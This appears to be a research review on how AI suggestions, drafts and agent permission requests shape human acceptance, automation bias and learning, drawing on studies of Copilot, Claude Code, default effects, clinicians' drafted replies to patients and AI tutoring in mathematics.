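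Programmers using Copilot spent more time checking suggestions than doing anything else, 22.4% of the average session, compared with about 14% for writing new code. Checking and editing suggestions together took about a third. Without Copilot they would have spent longer writing, and the study had no group who worked without it, so these figures don't show whether Copilot saved or lost time overall.

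Participants used one of the labels, "deferring thought", 61 times, for accepting a suggestion without fully checking it and planning to do so later. Some wanted to see the code in the editor's usual colours, which make it easier to read than grey text. Others couldn't judge the suggestion yet. In one session, Copilot was writing a program for logistic regression line by line and suggested a line that called a function named "cost", which didn't exist. Copilot suggested the function itself several suggestions later, so the programmer had to accept the early line to see whether it made sense.

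Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without checking them first, compared with 18% of those they had checked beforehand. Both groups of suggestions were about the same length, so length doesn't explain the difference. Participants checked 53% of the previously unchecked suggestions immediately after accepting them, and with the rest they moved on to something else, at least for the moment. Including checks made after acceptance raised the average checking time for these suggestions from about 3 seconds to 15.

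The study used Copilot as it was in August 2022, and 11 of the 21 participants had never used it before. Newer models make different mistakes, and people's habits may have changed in the four years since. The log's limitation is still relevant, because a suggestion that someone accepts and plans to check later looks the same in the log as one they accept quickly and confidently.

Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the suggestions that survive for some time, such as ten minutes. This would exclude those that a programmer accepts to get a better look and then deletes. But code can survive because it is right or because nobody went back to it, so programmers who put off checking suggestions and then forget would also have a high survival rate.

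### What an acceptance can mean

People may accept a suggestion because they have read it and agree with it, because it is close enough and saves typing, or because they intend to check it later. They may also just want something to edit. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a flawed suggestion can be a useful template, possibly more useful than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes.

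Acceptances are much easier to predict when the programmer's activity is known. Using the labelled sessions, Mozannar's team built a model that predicted acceptance from the suggestion, the surrounding code and the other logged data, and it was right 62% of the time. A second model, which also had the programmer's own label for what they were doing, was right 84% of the time. Participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions that appeared while they were thinking about new code to write, and 98% of those for which they were deferring thought. The 98% figure is high almost by definition, since "deferring thought" describes a way of accepting a suggestion.

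Acceptance also depends on how much users trust the tool in general. In 2022, Google began automatically checking suggestions for certain errors, such as references to things that don't exist. In the programming language Go, about 8% of suggestions had contained errors that would stop the program from compiling, and the check removed 80% of those. Even if users had never accepted any of these, removing them would have raised the acceptance rate by only about 7%. Tabachnyk and Nikolov report that the rate for single-line suggestions rose to 1.9 times its earlier level within six weeks, compared with 1.3 times in languages without the check. They presume that users had come to trust the suggestions more. The languages differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is right, users were accepting many suggestions they would have turned down a few weeks earlier, although most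 were no better.

The way edits are displayed can also affect how often people accept them. Google's editor has a feature called Transform Code, in which an engineer selects some code and describes the change they want. In a randomised test, Tabachnyk and colleagues changed only the display of the resulting edits, highlighting just the lines that had changed and marking those that had merely moved. Engineers spent 7% less time reviewing the edits and accepted 2.2% more of them, or 4.5% more of the larger ones. The clearer display may have helped them recognise good edits sooner or made them less thorough. Either is possible, because the test didn't measure how many bad edits they accepted.

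The overall acceptance rate for Transform Code was 68%, compared with 45% for automatic suggestions. Google trained the two features differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the interface alone. The interface may still contribute, because an engineer who has asked for a change already knows roughly what the result should look like, while one interrupted by a suggestion may not.

Acceptance rates are some indication of whether people find an assistant useful. Ziegler and colleagues surveyed Copilot users and found that acceptance rate was the best single predictor of how productive people felt, ahead of survival and the other measures they tried. However, the correlation was 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between people (0.24² ≈ 0.06). The survey also measured perceived productivity rather than actual output. The researchers give the example of a developer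 with a faulty tab key who accepts 80% of suggestions by accident and probably gets no more done as a result.

A high acceptance rate can therefore occur in very different situations. An editor that suggests only closing brackets could have a rate near 100% while giving almost no help and doing no harm. An expert might accept nearly everything because the model predicts well what she was about to type. A beginner might do the same because he can't tell which suggestions are wrong, and of these users, only he has let the model's judgment replace his own. A low rate doesn't show that the suggestions had little effect, because users can learn from a suggestion they reject. In the opinion experiments, even people who accepted no text may have shifted toward the assistant's view.

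### Approving what an agent does

With coding agents, people accept or reject actions rather than suggestions in grey text. An agent is a model with tools that let it act, for instance by editing files, running commands and testing the result. The user describes a task, and the agent may take dozens of steps to complete it. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

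Meta had an agent fix failing software tests and propose each fix to an engineer, who decided whether to accept it into the company's code. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* reports that engineers accepted 25.5% of nearly 1,600 proposals over three months. An automatic judge had already removed some of the weaker proposals, so this rate also depends on the threshold for showing one to an engineer.

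Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task.

The 97% figure alone can't establish that many users click through without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If 98% of commands are harmless, an attentive reviewer will approve 98% of them, and most requests probably are for routine commands. The 39% figure does show that users haven't stopped making decisions. A plan sets out choices people have preferences about, and it arrives before the work begins, when a change takes little work. But users may also just have more to object to in a plan than in a command that lists the files in a folder.

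Researchers can tell careful approval from habit only by including requests that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were in a test environment with no project of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result as part of its case for asking users less often. Even so, a refusal rate this low is hard to explain without a good deal of reflexive clicking, which could not be inferred from the 97% alone.

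Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. It also reports that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how people's oversight of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

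Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures also fit less favorable explanations. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start. Not every interruption means the user caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% happened because Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

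In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except for users who had chosen a different setting. A second program now checks each action, blocks those it classifies as risky, and allows the rest. The agent used to stop at its next request for approval if the user did nothing, but now it continues, so most of its actions in these sessions will never be counted in an approval rate.

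## Experiments on pre-filled answers and automation bias

Long before Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, psychologists and economists had tested defaults in other settings by preselecting an option for some people and leaving others to choose it themselves. *When and why defaults influence decisions* pools 58 such datasets, covering 73,675 people. Preselecting an option made people more likely to end up with it, by d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the difference averaged about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. The default clearly worked in 46 datasets, made no detectable difference in ten and had the opposite effect in two.

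These studies compare one default with its opposite, so they can't measure how far either one moves people from what they would choose with nothing preselected. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ donation experiment that also included a group with no default. When donation was the default, 82% of participants agreed to donate, compared with 42% when not donating was the default and 79% when they had to choose with nothing preselected. Compared with the free choice, the donation default raised agreement by 3 points and the opposite default lowered it by 37. The effect size is about d = 0.86 between the two defaults, but about 0.08 between the donation default and the free choice.

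An AI draft usually replaces an empty box, not a draft that says the opposite, so the 0.68 figure is a poor estimate of its effect. If the draft says what most people would have written anyway, it may change very little, even if nearly everyone keeps it.

### The dispute over publication bias

Averages like these can also be too high because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Most of the debate about this publication bias has been about nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose any option. Defaults are one type of nudge, and reminders are another. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues averaged 447 effects from 212 publications and got d = 0.43.

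Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several models of publication bias and gives more weight to those that fit best. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12 (0 to 0.43), and the evidence was inconclusive. With only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for this group was 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if there was an average effect as if there was none. The estimate for nudges that only provide information fell to zero in both analyses.

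Many readers took this to mean that nudges don't work. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues reply that they would now title their letter "No Overall Evidence", because an average near zero is compatible with some nudges working. They estimate that 21.5% of the effects exceed d = 0.3 after correction. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects that the studies are too different for any average, corrected or not, to mean much. For example, the largest effect in the dataset, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers cleared their plates, so the amounts they ate hardly varied, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation inflated the effect. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about d = 0.80.

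Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes a more technical objection. About 91% of the observed effects are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a bell curve, and if the curve is centred near zero, almost half of the effects must be negative. This would mean that researchers found these negative effects and didn't publish them. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones, and few results went unpublished, so they can't show which explanation is right. This weakens the claim that the true average is zero, but it doesn't show that the original estimate of 0.43 was correct.

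*Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises a larger analysis that combined 14 meta-analyses and more than 1,600 studies. The corrected average effect was again indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which nudges work.

### What survives for defaults

The evidence is stronger for defaults than for nudges in general. The 2019 meta-analysis checked for missing studies and found that, if anything, large effects were underreported, though its authors warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives d = 0.58 for defaults, but from only 14 results, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the organ donation experiment and again found a default effect, though a smaller one. In another well-known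 experiment, on email marketing, the default effect didn't replicate, and the wording of the question seemed to matter instead.

A large field trial is more convincing than any of these averages. Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020), in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, studied a Californian electricity company that was introducing prices that vary with the time of day. The company randomly invited some households to join the new plan and enrolled others unless they declined. Only 20% of the invited households joined, while more than 90% of those enrolled by default stayed. Selective publication can't create a gap of 70 points within a randomised trial, although this was one default in one setting. (An earlier version of the trial is also among the studies in the 2019 meta-analysis.)

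Whether households joined or stayed had little to do with how much money they stood to save. Fowlie and colleagues conclude that inattention explains this better than the effort of switching. Most of the households that stayed had never really made a decision. They still responded to the new prices, cutting their peak use by about half as much as the households that had volunteered.

An AI draft is harder to ignore than a letter from an electricity company because the user has to open it before sending it. But users can still pay little attention to a particular sentence, and a wrong sentence can matter more than whether they use the draft at all.

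### Drafted replies to patients

Some hospitals use language models to draft doctors' replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025, most of them using simulated or anonymised messages. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. The drafts were longer than clinicians' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafts can give doctors more editing to do.

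These doctors edited far more often than the British adults in Röttger and colleagues' experiment on political opinions. Doctors are responsible for what they tell patients, and they know facts about the patient that the draft may lack. Personal preference was another reason to edit. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, some physicians disliked the "overly nice" tone or the frequent recommendations to book an appointment, while another said of the empathetic tone that "it makes me feel better sending it".

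A doctor can change the greeting of a drafted reply and cut two paragraphs while leaving the medical advice untouched. Studies that count changed words will record this as a heavy edit, so frequent editing doesn't show that the doctor's judgment determined the reply. In one simulation, replies that physicians wrote with GPT-4 drafts were closer in content to the drafts than to replies written without them. Physicians writing on their own were more likely to recommend direct clinical action, while those with a draft gave more of the general education and self-care advice that GPT-4 had supplied.

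This might have been an improvement for some patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small comparison by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals rated GPT-3.5's replies as more empathetic and readable than doctors' replies, with no significant difference in accuracy. But in the GPT-4 simulation, physicians judged that 11 of 156 draft assessments involved a risk of severe harm or death if the draft went out unedited.

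In 2025, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI drafts to test whether doctors would catch them, and some doctors sent the drafts without correcting the errors. This is much stronger evidence of automation bias than a low rate of editing. Because doctors also make mistakes when they write alone, a further group answering the same messages without drafts would show how many of the errors the drafts had caused.

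Wrong advice can also affect clinical decisions. A study of antidepressant prescribing found that clinicians chose less accurately with incorrect AI recommendations than with none. In a study of mental health emergencies, biased recommendations swayed both experts and non-experts, while people who had no recommendations showed no bias.

### A wrong label on an easy task

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) cites both studies in its introduction and reports three experiments on what happens after the advice stops. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, as positive or negative for a fictitious disease, depending on which colour was more common. The task resembles data annotation in which a language model supplies a label first and a person confirms or corrects it, although here the "AI" was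 a fixed set of labels that the researchers had written.

In the first experiment, 169 students classified 60 samples. About half of the students saw an AI label above each sample. The label was correct for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, all of which had the same 40/60 mix of colours. Participants without labels misjudged an average of 0.7 of those ten, while participants with labels misjudged 2.2 (d = 0.59). Both groups made almost no mistakes on the other samples. The wrong labels therefore misled people about something they could see for themselves, though most people rejected most of the wrong labels.

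The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples that everyone classified without help. People who had previously seen the AI's labels still got 18% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 5% of those who had always worked alone. They also chose the AI's answer more often on five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where neither answer was correct. On average, they chose it for 2.9 of the five, compared with 2.2 for the other group.

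People who had relied on labels may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned the AI's mistake as if it were the rule. Vicente and Matute think the equal samples support the second explanation. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was removed, which also fits learning better than a brief lapse of attention.

Judging alone first apparently did not protect people in that experiment. Half of the 197 participants classified 40 samples without help and then 40 with the AI, while the others did the reverse. Those who began alone got 7% of the 40/60 samples wrong. Once the AI was on, they got 37% wrong, the same share as people who had worked with the AI from the start.

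However, they had not judged the same samples beforehand. When the AI was on, its label appeared with each new sample, so they never had to commit to an answer before seeing the label. The experiment shows that knowing how to do a task isn't enough, but it doesn't test designs that make people answer each question first.

Error rates also varied widely between people. In the group that began without AI assistance, the standard deviation of the assisted error rate was 41 percentage points, not far from the highest value possible with an average of 37%. Some people must have followed nearly every wrong label while others followed almost none. Noticing the AI's mistakes wasn't enough to distinguish these people, since 81% of all participants in the third experiment said they had noticed some.

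### When the person answers first

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. They answered every question before seeing an AI's answer, and could then change their own.

The AI was an image-recognition program trained on the answers of 50 earlier participants, who called 53% of the sets sad when exactly half were. The program learned their bias and called 65% of new sets sad. When training answers are inconsistent, a program can improve its predictions by leaning toward the more common answer, and this made a small human bias much larger.

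When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 33% of the time. People given the chance to reconsider without a second opinion changed only 4% of their answers. The more important result was a shift in participants' first answers. At baseline, they called 49.9% of the sets of faces sad. This rose to an average of 56.3% over 300 rounds with the AI, and to 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same set, so they could not have been copying it.

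Glickman and Sharot then misled some participants about the source of the answers. Some saw the AI's answers but believed they came from another person, and others saw a person's answers but believed they came from an AI. Each of the four groups had 50 people.

| Real source of the answers | Source participants believed in | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" first answers over baseline |
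|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Person | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Person | Person | 11% | 0.9 points |

Whether people changed an answer depended mostly on whether they were told the other answer came from an AI or a person. When told it came from an AI, they deferred about a third of the time, even if it really came from another person. The lasting change in their own judgment depended more on the answers themselves. The AI was more consistently biased than the human participants, so its pattern was easier to pick up. The AI label added to the effect over time, but people also absorbed some of the bias when they thought they were learning from a person.

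Calling something an AI strongly affected people's immediate decisions, while the model's behaviour had at least as much effect on what they learned. An interface that makes people defer less could therefore reduce how often they switch answers without fully protecting their later judgment.

### Machine first or person first

Vicente and Matute's 37% and Glickman and Sharot's 33% measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the order makes little difference. The first is the share of samples people got wrong when the AI was wrong, and the second is the share of disagreements in which they switched, whether the AI was right or wrong. The tasks also differed in difficulty. People could classify the tissue samples almost perfectly on their own, while the participants who supplied the training answers for the faces were right only 63% of the time, so changing one's mind is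 much more reasonable on the second task.

The experiments also differed in which answer counted if the participant did nothing. In the faces experiment, participants' own answers stayed in place unless they changed them, so any tendency to leave things alone would have reduced the AI's influence. With the tissue samples, nothing was preselected and participants had to choose. When a reply box contains a draft, the doctor sees the machine's answer first, and it stays in place unless the doctor changes it. The two experiments may therefore understate how much a finished draft affects people, although doctors have more reason to be careful.

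In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), participants looked at photographs of strangers and picked two character traits that fitted each one. They judged 24 faces alone, then 24 new faces with traits recommended by a supposed AI. The researchers randomly assigned some people recommendations that followed gender stereotypes and others recommendations that went against them. Recommendations that followed the stereotypes strengthened them in people's choices, while those that went against them eliminated or even reversed them. Practice or tiredness can't explain these shifts, because they went in opposite directions. As with the tissue samples, making judgments alone first didn't prevent the influence.

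Recommendations that followed stereotypes had more influence than those that challenged them. Baumler and Daumé found the reverse in stories that were already strongly stereotyped without suggestions.

To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to give people the same questions and AI answers, and randomly vary only whether the AI answer appears before or after the person's own. Even then, answering first has two effects that are easy to confuse. It stops the AI from shaping the person's first answer to that question, and it gives the person a position they may be reluctant to abandon when the AI is right.

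### Keeping, anchoring and trusting

Suppose an AI draft tells a patient with a new rash to wait a week, when the doctor, writing alone, would have asked to see the patient the next day. The doctor might leave the sentence in because deleting it takes some thought. She might change it to "in the next few days", pulled toward the draft without accepting it, which psychologists call anchoring. Or she might assume that the system has read the whole medical record and has a good reason for the advice. The patient waits longer in every case, and a researcher couldn't tell why from a log of the final reply.

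Researchers can test for the tendency to keep existing text by putting the same draft inside the reply box for half of the doctors and beside an empty box for the rest. Both groups would read the same words from the same source, and only what happens if they do nothing would differ. This wouldn't fully isolate the tendency, because a draft inside the box might also seem more strongly endorsed than one beside it. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* revisits earlier evidence that people see a default as an implicit recommendation. Telling both groups that a coin flip decided where the draft appeared would help reduce this difference.

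Trust is easier to isolate. Glickman and Sharot did so by changing the name of the source while keeping the answers the same. They also isolated it in another task, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, then split 100% of the weight in a joint answer between their own estimate and an algorithm's. Because participants had not yet seen the algorithm's estimate, they could not keep it or be anchored by it, so the weight reflected only their opinion of the algorithm from earlier rounds.

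Anchoring is the hardest of the three to observe because a visible answer nearly always has a source that people may trust a little. An experiment could show doctors a reply they know was written for a different patient, remove it, and then ask them to write their own. If their advice moved toward the reply, neither trust nor reluctance to edit would explain the shift well. Comparing them with doctors who had seen no reply would show the size of the effect.

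No answer was pre-filled in the experiments with tissue samples, so the errors can't be explained by participants keeping a default, but the experiments can't fully separate anchoring from trust. In the first two, people who made more mistakes also rated the AI as more accurate and helpful, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.64. In the third, these correlations were close to zero. Participants rated the AI after the task, so the correlations in the first two may be partly due to people who followed the AI without noticing its mistakes and so had no reason to rate it badly.

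### When following the AI is the right choice

If an experiment measures only the cases where the AI is wrong, following the AI will look harmful, even if it is the best policy overall. The AI in Vicente and Matute's first experiment was right 83% of the time. Participants working alone were right about 98% of the time, so they had nothing to gain from its advice. But someone who was right only 63% of the time alone would gain 20 percentage points by always following the same AI. They would also repeat all ten of its mistakes, so on those ten samples they would look like an extreme case of automation bias.

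The AI in the faces experiment was slightly more accurate than the people whose answers it had learned from (66% versus 63%). If the people who worked with it were about as accurate as those earlier participants, it was right in slightly more than half of their disagreements. Switching a third of the time was therefore not in itself a sign of poor judgment. Glickman and Sharot write that learning an AI's bias can be rational for someone who believes the AI is better at the task. The participants could not see that the AI's mistakes leaned in one direction.

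The dots experiment shows the benefit of good advice more clearly because the researchers controlled each algorithm's accuracy. One always gave the correct percentage. A second overestimated the rightward movement by about 25 points on average, and a third was equally inaccurate but erred in both directions. Working with the correct algorithm reduced the average error in people's own first estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5. The biased one shifted their estimates about 2 points to the right, and the erratic one didn't shift them in either direction. In follow-up studies where people worked longer with a single algorithm, the improvement from the correct one grew to about 3.6 points and the shift from the biased one to about 5.

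Participants thought that the correct algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. By the researchers' measures, the two influences were equally large.

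## Experiments that change the interface and keep the model

Most experiments on AI advice either change the AI's recommendations or compare people with and without AI. One of the largest experiments that gave people the same model in different ways took place in mathematics lessons.

### Hints instead of answers

In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey practised mathematics with or without help from GPT-4. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which *PNAS* published in 2025. About 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem used the same concept as a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted toward the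 students' grades.

The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only in how students practiced. Some classes had just their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window with a hidden prompt directing GPT-4 to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same window and model but had a longer prompt directing GPT-4 to ask what the student had tried, give hints and never give the full solution. The prompt counts as part of the interface here because it determined whether students received answers or hints.

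| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The scores for the two AI groups are the average of the group with books and notes plus the researchers' estimated effects. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was about 5 points out of 100, or d = 0.19, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged (−3 to +2 points), so it prevented the loss but produced no measurable extra learning.

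Students with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. GPT Tutor also took 13% more of the students' time than GPT Base.

The result is harder to interpret because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in more than being less likely to give answers. Its prompt also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had neither, and when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time.

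The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* helps to separate the two by analyzing individual problems. On problems that GPT Base always got right, the paper's estimates imply that GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 points and GPT Tutor by 34. Most of GPT Tutor's advantage on practice problems therefore seems to come from having the correct solutions. But on the matching exam problems, students who had used GPT Base still scored about 6 points lower than those who had used GPT Tutor, although the separate estimates behind this gap are imprecise. If wrong answers had caused the exam loss, it should have been concentrated on the problems GPT Base got wrong, but GPT Base's errors of logic had no detectable effect on students' scores on the matching exam problems.

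The chat logs suggest another cause. Students with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor increasingly made their own attempts or asked for help with a step. So the hints probably protected learning, and the solutions probably improved the practice scores. An extra group with a version of GPT Base that had the correct solutions and gave them out freely could have settled this.

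The 2023 version of GPT-4 is far behind current models, which rarely get school mathematics wrong. Students who copy from a current model would probably score close to 100% on practice problems, and teachers would find it even harder to notice that they hadn't learned the method. A better model wouldn't obviously help them learn. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4. This is weak evidence, because the studies also differ in their students and tasks.

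Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said the team had tested a single tool with fairly simple prompts (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Sungu called for more work on long-term learning, which exams at the end of practice sessions can't measure.

### When questions are not enough

Even if hints protect learning better than answers, a semester-long trial with 329 students suggests that an assistant shouldn't only ask questions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes the trial, in which Alsaiari and colleagues randomly gave students different kinds of AI feedback on their work. Students who got direct instructions had nearly three times the odds of revising their work as students who got only reflective questions. Feedback that combined instructions with questions led to the most revision (27.5%). Beginners often couldn't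 turn a reflective question into a change they knew how to make.

A student can carry out an instruction without understanding it, so revising doesn't necessarily mean learning. Still, the trial shows a drawback of withholding answers, since someone who doesn't know what to do next may do nothing.

Withholding part of the answer can also make errors harder to catch. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of this research, cites a study in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when shown a partial solution than when shown no explanation, and less still when shown the complete solution. The review also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem.

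These results fit with the Turkish experiment if we distinguish learning from checking. A student finding the slope of a line learns more by working it out than by reading it. An engineer approving a finished calculation needs to see every step, because they can't find an error in a step that is missing. An interface that leaves out steps could therefore help the student build skill but let the engineer miss mistakes.

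### Help that people have to ask for

GPT Base and GPT Tutor gave help only after the student wrote to them, whereas inline suggestions appear without a request. It is hard to find experiments that test how much this matters by giving people the same model and varying only whether its help appears unasked. Studies of help on request mostly compare people who asked with people who didn't.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could request AI help only in the second. The researchers randomly varied the cost of that help. In the third phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People who found the puzzles hard were probably more likely to ask, so this gap can't be read as the effect of the help. Comparing the groups that faced different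 costs is a promising way around this problem. A higher cost makes people ask less without changing how good they are at puzzles, so later differences between these groups would have to come from the help itself.

Fan also describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which AI assistance lowered later performance without AI by about d = 0.42. The harm was concentrated among people who requested solutions instead of hints. Participants could get either from the same assistant, so this difference may reflect who chose solutions as much as the kind of help they received.

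The same problem affects the best-known trial on learning to code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that was new to them. They had up to 35 minutes and knew a quiz would follow. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked.

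Everyone took the quiz without AI. The group that had been given the assistant averaged 50%, and the other group averaged 67% (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). With only 26 people in each group, the true effect size could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, which was not a significant difference, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

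The quiz result that Anthropic describes as "17% lower" isn't comparable to the 17% exam loss in Turkey. The programmers scored 17 percentage points below the control group, which is a quarter of that group's score, while the Turkish students lost 17% of a low average, or 5 points.

This randomised result shows the effect of having an assistant at all, so it doesn't compare interfaces. People discussing design quote a different part of the study, in which the researchers used screen recordings to sort the assistant's users into six patterns of use. Anthropic gives the size of each group.

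| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

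The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and finished slightly sooner. Their way of using the assistant may not have caused this, because they chose it themselves, and programmers who already understood the ideas behind Trio were perhaps the most likely to need only a conceptual answer. The researchers also used the scores themselves to separate "high-scoring" from "low-scoring" patterns, and the top score comes from two people. Anthropic states that this analysis doesn't establish cause.

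Contractor and Reyes, whose trial with 211 people Fan also summarises, found the opposite overall result but a similar pattern. Access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. So having an assistant need not reduce learning, and asking for explanations is again associated with better outcomes. Researchers could test whether it causes them by randomly giving some programmers an assistant that explains concepts but refuses to write code.

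### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing changes only what the person must do first, unlike hints, which change what the model gives. Modern research on cognitive forcing starts with a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues. They found that delaying the AI's recommendation, or making people commit to their own answer first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but that people disliked the designs that worked best.

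Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. None of the three forcing designs tested reduced the bias from AI recommendations. They failed most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, presumably the people these designs are meant to help.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer tasks. Its 214 participants clicked a button for help with a writing task, and the AI produced a plan and a draft. Before they could review the draft, one group had to identify unstated assumptions in the plan, a second had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

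The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing reported mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Together with the complaints in 2021, this suggests that a company choosing between such designs by user satisfaction could easily drop the most effective one.

In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) tested a short reflection step with a much more recent model, GPT-5.4. The 342 students, all at one Chinese university, answered 24 questions about logic, data and the credibility of claims. Every student first answered alone. A third then gave a final answer, a third consulted ChatGPT before giving theirs, and the rest consulted ChatGPT and answered three reflection questions before giving theirs. The reflection questions asked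 for the student's own reason for the answer, which part of ChatGPT's explanation had evidence behind it, and what would make the student reject its recommendation.

| | No AI | Open ChatGPT | ChatGPT with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |
| Final confidence (0–100) | 68.4 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| Seconds per question with AI | – | 86.4 | 104.7 |

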